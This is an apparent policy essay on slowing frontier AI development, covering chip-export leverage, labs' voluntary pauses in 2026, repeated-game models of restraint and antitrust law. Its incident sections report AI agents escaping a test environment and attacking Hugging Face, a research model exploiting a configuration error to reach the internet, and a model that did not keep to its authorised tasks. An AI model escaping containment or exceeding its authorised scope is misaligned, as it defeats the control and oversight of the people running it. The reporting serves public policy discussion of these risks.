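An AI agreement could use access to advanced chips the way the Montreal Protocol used trade. Members would sell chips to each other and refuse to sell them to anyone who stayed out. This would hurt an outsider much more than a small tariff and would also slow its AI development. The United States could not do this alone, because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines those factories depend on. For countries with no frontier developers, a reliable supply of chips could be a reward for joining, much as the Montreal fund was for poorer countries.

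The United States already restricts China's access, but not to bring it into an agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules again, including those on Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent described the aim as staying ahead. A penalty can persuade a country to join only if joining would end the penalty, and Washington hasn't offered to lift the controls in return for Chinese restraint. As they stand, the controls may put China further behind, which would give an agreement among American companies more time, but they give China no reason to slow down.

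The main objection is that excluding a country pushes it to develop its own technology faster. Scott observes in *Beyond the Space Race* that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have kept innovating around the export controls. Bessent himself said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If so, the controls still slow it down, but each year of exclusion gives it more reason to develop replacements. Once it has them, a promise of American chips will be worth little to it.

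The ozone treaty avoided this problem because countries that joined could buy the substitutes and poorer ones got help to pay for them. An offer of chips to China in return for a promise to go slowly would need similar care, because China could use the chips to train a frontier model if it broke the promise. Sellers could reduce the risk by delivering the chips in stages or placing them in data centres that inspectors can visit. American companies would have to accept the same inspections, or China would have good reason to see the offer as another way of keeping it behind.

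## Voluntary restraint among AI developers since 2023

No government has offered AI developers chips or anything else in return for going slower, so any restraint so far has been voluntary. In theory, rivals might hold back because they fear retaliation or because a visible accident has alarmed them. The companies' record since 2023 is a first, rough test of both ideas.

### The 2023 letter and the first promises

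On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every key developer would join, and it wanted governments to step in if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk signed in the same month he set up xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter and didn't commit to a pause.

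In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, the failure of the 2023 pause letter is weak evidence of how developers behave once they think the danger is close. However, a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would also have had a reason to reject a pause.

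In July 2023, seven AI companies told the White House that they would test models before release and protect them from theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those levels. These levels could have worked like catch limits in a fishery, but each company set its own, much as the mackerel states set their own quotas, and nobody could penalise a company that exceeded them.

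### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several companies wrote exceptions into their safety policies in case a rival was less careful. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

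In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its 2024 policy added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the change to competitive pressure.

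These clauses look a little like trigger strategies, since a company that lowers its standards can expect others to follow. But a trigger only deters a rival if the response leaves the rival worse off than mutual restraint would have. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing, a discount factor of 0.5 was enough to sustain restraint. But OpenAI would loosen its requirements only part of the way. If that left the defector with 2 instead of 1, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.67. If it left the defector with 3 or more, the threat would not deter defection, however patient the companies were.

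OpenAI's clause at least refers to another company's release, which everyone can see. But a rival could race for months on unreleased models, and OpenAI didn't promise to restore its requirements if the rival reformed. The clause is therefore closer to a way for OpenAI to drop its requirements after giving notice than to a threat against rivals.

Anthropic's condition of February 2026 is more clearly an exit, because it depends on how close a rival is and not on what the rival does. Anthropic would not have to pause if a competitor were a few weeks behind, even a careful one. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does the opposite, waiting for a rival when its lead is small and racing when its lead is large. That leader is confident that the follower will slow down too, and Anthropic presumably is not.

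Stating the condition openly has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure misleads the public and gives rivals no reason to reciprocate. The argument about small contributions is weaker, because every company can use it. If five companies each contribute 2 percentage points of a 10 per cent risk, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place.

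### The Hugging Face incident and the August pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI tested about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to Holland & Knight, this was the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

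The incident fits the definition of a warning shot, and it slowed development for a while. In August, OpenAI suspended some of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Holland & Knight treat the pauses as a response to the incident, while Voss links the delay of the largest run to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both explanations may be right, since the incident had shown what such models could do.

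Anthropic had found similar but less severe problems in its own tests. On 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company made its pause conditional on anyone else's, and the dates come from the companies.

After the incident, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

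Signing the statement committed nobody to slow down, and the signatories wanted different things. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the laboratories would design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The statement shows that many people in competing companies saw the same problem, but not how many of them would accept a particular limit.

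### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published his essay, arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believed had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to one of them, admitting independent evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and an understanding with authoritarian governments, required the agreement of others.

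Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour, and Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that they needed to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Three days later, Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

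None of the three supporters named a limit or a date, so they gave up nothing by offering support. Altman went further by also promising to match the commitment on evaluators, but that promise was about access, not speed. The episode shows that rivals can quickly copy a modest step that one of them takes alone, but not that they would copy one that required a major sacrifice.

Altman had already told a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training would have freed chips for paying customers, so it might have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared.

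David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they wanted rules that favoured them or were playing politics before an election. The challenge was reasonable, but in a prisoner's dilemma even an honest company might decline it. Amodei had written that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

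### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

Eight days after the essay, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

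OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. This was 22 days after it had restarted training, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

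The pause must have put OpenAI at some disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company later called the competitive disadvantage real and complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. That complaint is as much about monitoring as about competition. But OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to pause, and it had a strong reason to stop a model from reaching the open internet whatever they were doing.

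Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. In internal tests it had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks. Cancelling a nearly finished product is a more visible sacrifice than delaying one, because outsiders can see that it isn't on sale, though they can't see whether the company uses it internally. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release, since customers would have noticed the agent exceeding its instructions.

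On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised to maintain internal controls and, as Anthropic described it, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers safety checks and not the speed of development, so a company could honour it fully while racing to build more advanced AI.

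### Which promises the companies had kept by December

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave evaluators access within ten weeks of Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks neither has made that access fully employee-like, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. The companies have therefore kept the promise reasonably well, but not completely.

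The evidence on whether developers have slowed down is harder to interpret. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on CNBC, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing frontier models after September and said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that by the end of that month Anthropic had paused further general releases of frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

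Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same account, filling some of the gap left by OpenAI's cancelled release. This looks like free riding, since Google benefited from its rival's caution after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. The releases suggest that Google didn't hold back the models it had. They don't show whether it sped up because others had slowed down, since it had probably been building the models well before OpenAI's September pause.

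On 30 November, Amodei announced a larger step. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

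According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model for at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and would recover some of the lost time.

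Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If every American developer delayed by six weeks while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the delay would use up about a fifth of the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI had estimated in January.

Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. If a company trained such a model every three months, the wait would cover about 15 per cent of each cycle, and its researchers could still use the previous model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow development much more because it would cover between two-thirds and nearly all of the same cycle.

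A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. They suggested perplexity as the main measure, but Pachocki conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

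The table compares what the companies gave up with what anyone else could confirm.

| Step in 2026 | What it gave up | Conditional on rivals? | Could outsiders check it? | Did a rival use the opening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | Two weeks of some training, and a hold on its largest run until 28 August | No | Only from OpenAI's account | No clear sign |
| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks of riskier training and outside cyber tests | No | Only from Anthropic's account | No clear sign |
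| Employees' statement | Nothing | Yes, it asked for joint action | The signatures were public | Nothing to use |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of its most advanced training | No | Partly, and 22 days late | Too short to tell |
| White House accord | Some freedom from outside scrutiny | It was a joint promise | Partly, through auditors | It left everyone free to race |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | No | The release, but not internal use | Google released four models that autumn |
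| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks of pre-training | No | METR has access, but to assess risk and not speed | Too early to tell |

Every measurable sacrifice came from a company acting alone. The steps that needed other companies to act produced statements and an accord that did not limit the speed of development. No company made its restraint depend on a rival's, so these pauses don't show whether reciprocity works among AI developers. The companies may have avoided explicit deals partly because a joint slowdown could break competition law.

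### Why the companies slowed down

Visible harm best explains the pauses of August and September. They closely followed incidents, and OpenAI's September pause ended once it had fixed the faults it found. The pauses give some hope that warning shots can restrain competition, but stopping to fix faults isn't the same as agreeing to slow development. OpenAI would have had good reason to secure its systems even without competitors, and each pause ended within weeks.

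Anthropic's delay is different, because Amodei says that no incident caused it. It may be the closest example so far of pacing as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, in which a leading firm waits for safety work to catch up. The risk of theft could explain part of the delay more simply. If a thief copied the weights of Anthropic's next model, a rival could benefit from an enormous investment for almost nothing, so even a company that cared only about profit might postpone training until it could prevent that.

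The prospect of new laws may also have influenced the companies. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause, and the Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, the same month Anthropic plans to start its training run. If companies slowed down because they expected legislation, their restraint was voluntary only in a weak sense and could fade if the legislation failed. No legislation had passed by the end of November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks had gone by since Amodei's first essay without a new law or any real enforcement. Amodei now argues that only a legal requirement can ensure that everyone complies.

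Financial incentives could have pushed the companies toward restraint or away from it. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A serious accident just before the sale would have been disastrous, which gave Anthropic an extra reason for caution that autumn. But it announced the training delay eleven days after the sale. If it had wanted to impress buyers with its caution, it should have announced the delay before the sale.

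Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, by 5 per cent according to Actualno and 16 per cent according to UA.News. The company also joined a major share index that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. The journalist Reed Albergotti argued that slowing down can help the laboratories financially, because each more capable model costs far more than the last. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its share sale. Altman said in September that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The postponement might have been a real sacrifice, but OpenAI was recovering from a major security failure and could have had other reasons to wait.

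Pressure from employees has received less attention in models of the race. Ya Libnan reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company has reason to listen to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this influence part of a strategy he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

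Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates offer whatever praise they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that this strategy works best if a company stays near the front of the race, which encourages others to go faster. The quick spread of promises about evaluators fits Amodei's account. Slowing down had not spread in the same way by early December. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's six-week delay by proposing shared standards rather than delaying as well.

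Nobody outside the companies knows how fast they would have developed AI without these pauses. A company could announce a delay that it needed anyway because it lacked chips or staff, or slow down without telling anyone. There were also too few pauses, all within a few months, to separate the effect of the accidents from that of the political attention they attracted.

Amodei has promised to stop altogether if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz points out that he hasn't explained how he would find that out. A more practical test may come in January. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security by then, it will have to decide whether to extend the delay while its competitors continue to train and release new models.

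## Competition law and agreements to slow down

AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, however good their reasons. If the only two bakers in a town agree to bake a fifth fewer loaves, their customers pay more for bread or go without. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to prevent such deals. Economists use the same repeated-game model to explain how cartels survive and how rivals could sustain restraint, so whatever makes cartels harder to run may make pacing harder too. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* whether an agreement to slow new AI capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

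### How a US court would judge a slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, though courts read it as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A court would first ask whether the companies had made an agreement, which doesn't have to be written or secret. If one developer delays a model and another reads about it and does the same, they haven't broken this law, even if the first hoped the second would follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't sue over parallel behaviour alone and must allege facts that suggest an agreement.

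The court would then ask whether the agreement cuts output. Holland & Knight warns that a limit on the pace of development could count as an output restriction, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) puts such restrictions first among the legal concerns about this kind of cooperation. A slowdown could let people use more AI for a while, because chips that aren't training new models can serve customers. But those customers would get less capable models than competition would have given them.

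Holland & Knight think the outcome would depend on whether the court examines the agreement's effects. Courts condemn a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to limit competition, without doing so. In 1990, the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who wanted the city to pay them more for defending poor people, even though better pay might have led to a better defence. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason. The people suing have to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the people suing can reply that something less restrictive would have helped as much.

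Agreements that restrict competition are hard to justify on safety grounds. A society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The argument for slowing AI development by agreement is uncomfortably close to theirs, because it also treats competition as the source of the danger.

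Companies could still argue that safety work improves the market. If customers can't judge how safe a model is, joint testing might give them the confidence to buy one. This argument supports benefits to customers much better than it supports protecting people who never use the product, who could be most of the victims of a disaster.

### When a slowdown is part of a larger project

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued for pacing on the basis of ancillary restraints, which are limits on competition that support a legitimate joint project and are reasonably necessary for it. For example, two developers that test each other's models for dangerous behaviour might agree not to release a model until its tests are finished. A court would probably weigh the benefits of that delay. If the developers instead agreed to train nothing larger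 for a year, they would have to explain why the tests couldn't go ahead without the pause.

The argument is therefore strongest for short delays tied to particular tests. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful. But the firm thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation, because a pact between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what the law prohibits.

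Roger Alford, another former Justice Department antitrust official, has warned about agreements on quality, which can harm buyers as much as price-fixing does because someone who pays the same price for a worse product is in effect paying more. Companies that agree on a safety standard might be setting either a minimum or a maximum level of safety.

In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel emissions technology. All three could clean diesel exhaust better than EU law required, using a fluid called AdBlue that breaks down nitrogen oxides. For more than five years, they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could go between refills, and so assured each other that none would do better than the legal minimum. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for limiting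 technical development, with no price-fixing or division of customers.

The car makers held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous. That difference would help the developers argue that their agreement has benefits. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the gains, but only if they do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A slowdown that covered every frontier developer would have trouble meeting that condition.

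Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. Competition authorities reward the first member to confess, which gives every member of an unlawful agreement another reason to defect. A secret pact among AI developers would have the same weakness.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and later extended, gives US companies some antitrust protection for joint research. Courts must judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the members notify the authorities, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the joint project. Two developers could therefore register a shared safety laboratory and still have no protection for a promise to slow development of their own models.

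According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank, US guidelines from 2000 gave joint research a further presumption of legality if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. The authorities withdrew those guidelines in 2024, and ITIF wants the next ones to restore such protections. Even if they did, the presumption would be little use for an agreement to slow down. With six frontier developers, a research project among three could qualify because three rivals would remain, but an agreement to slow the frontier needs all six and so would leave no independent rivals.

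### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Scripps News, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to Legal 500, the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other leaders' same-day public replies as acceptance. They say the coordination began in July, when senior employees signed their joint statement about pacing.

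The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their complaint is about collective restraint replacing "individual accountability".

The public evidence for an agreement looks weak. None of the replies named a limit, and the companies' later pauses didn't depend on each other. Google also released several models that autumn, which would be odd if it belonged to a cartel to restrict them. Private messages could change this assessment. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Such contact is lawful, but lawyers could examine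 it for evidence of an agreement.

The case had made little progress by December. SpaceXAI tried to have the claims against it separated and sent to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton (2026)) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate them. Three days later, Legal 500 noted that the court had yet to answer the main question, whether rivals can agree to slow down at all.

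### What the law lets fishers do

In 1934 Congress passed the Fishermen's Collective Marketing Act, which lets fishers in the United States form associations to catch, process and sell fish together. The associations must operate for their members' mutual benefit, and the government can intervene if one restrains trade so much that prices rise unduly. Congress had given farmers similar rights in 1922. In both cases it was mostly thinking of small producers who had to sell to a few large buyers, so the Act is a poor argument for exempting some of the world's most valuable companies from competition law.

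A letter from the Justice Department is a closer precedent. In 1997, four companies with factory ships, which catch fish and process them on board, wanted to stop racing each other for Pacific whiting off the West Coast. The government set the total catch each year and reserved 34 per cent of the commercial catch for factory ships, but it didn't divide that share among the companies. They proposed to divide it themselves by contract, as the Pacific Whiting Conservation Cooperative, and asked the department whether it would sue.

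The department replied that it had no present intention of doing so. It reasoned that the agreement wouldn't reduce output, because regulators had already fixed how much the ships could catch. If the fleet's allowance is 34,000 tonnes, for example, the ships land that amount whether they race for it or share it out, but sharing saves them the expense of racing. The department added that slower fishing could help competition if crews got more food out of each fish and caught fewer fish of other species by accident.

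This reasoning doesn't currently apply to AI developers, because no public body has set a limit on their total output. If they chose the limit themselves, the agreement itself would reduce output. If a government first capped computing power or capability, an agreement to divide the allowance would look much more like the whiting cooperative. The four fishing companies also faced little threat from new competitors, because regulators restricted who could enter the fishery. A letter of this kind states only what the department plans to do and doesn't stop the companies' customers from suing.

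### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Many critics think the companies asking to slow down want a cartel. The Trump adviser David Sacks suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting rules that favour them. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

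The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could easily afford to comply with demanding regulations. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. A slowdown could also save the leading companies money, since each could put off an expensive training run without fear that the others would go ahead with theirs.

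The critics are right that rules imposing the same costs on every company protect the leaders. They are less convincing about a limit that applies only at the frontier, because it holds back the leaders and leaves smaller companies free to catch up. Such a limit would protect the leaders if it also bound newcomers, or if it gave each company a share based on its current size, as fisheries did when they gave the largest catch shares to the boats that had caught the most. The terms of an agreement are therefore a better guide to whether it protects the leaders than its supporters' motives, which nobody can check.

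### Three ways around the problem

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

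Several current and former officials think companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any laboratory with a concern to come and see him. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks, which covers technical details such as the signs of an attack. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are the hard questions for an agreement to slow down. New guidance would help, but as with the whiting letter, only an exemption from Congress could reliably stop private lawsuits.

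A second answer is for government to set the limit. Companies that obey a law don't need to agree with each other, and they may lobby for one together. A court could also impose a limit. In November 2026, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division, Google and Meta to block further development of the most advanced models, arguing that this development breaks California's laws against unfair business practices (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Such an order would bind Meta even though it has rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That would slow only OpenAI and leave its rivals free to overtake it.

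The third answer is restraint without agreement, which is already lawful. Each company sets its own pace, watches the others and responds. But such a trigger strategy works best when rivals know about it, and a public announcement that "we will slow down if you do" looks like an offer. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-hire company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. The accusation did not depend on the competitor accepting the invitation.

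The earlier repeated game gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Its payoffs are 5 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. The costs and delays in the table are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without legal protection | Lawsuits cost each company 1 for every round it takes part, and rivals notice a breach after one round | 0.75 |
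| Agreement under a waiver | No lawsuits, and rivals notice a breach after one round | 0.5 |
| Restraint without agreement | No lawsuits, but a breach stays hidden for four rounds | 0.84 |
| Limit set by government | A company that races loses more than 2 a round in penalties | Any |

Without protection, legal costs reduce the value of joint restraint from 3 to 2, so companies have to be more patient to sustain it. If the costs reached 2 a round, joint restraint would be worth no more than joint racing, and no threat could sustain it. A waiver removes those costs and, if it covers information about pace, could also let companies share what they need to detect a breach. But they would still have to punish defectors themselves, and a waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't let them agree on a limit.

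In this example, restraint without an agreement requires the most patience because companies take time to notice a breach. A company could lawfully shorten that delay by letting independent evaluators publish how fast it is moving. But it couldn't safely agree with its rivals on how much each should slow down, so they might end up in a dispute, as the mackerel-fishing states did, with each believing it was doing its share.

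A government penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, even in a single round. Repeated dealings then matter less for keeping companies within the limit, but they could still help companies share it. Like the whiting companies, AI developers could divide a public allowance by contract and report anyone who exceeded their share, so the regulator would have less to monitor.
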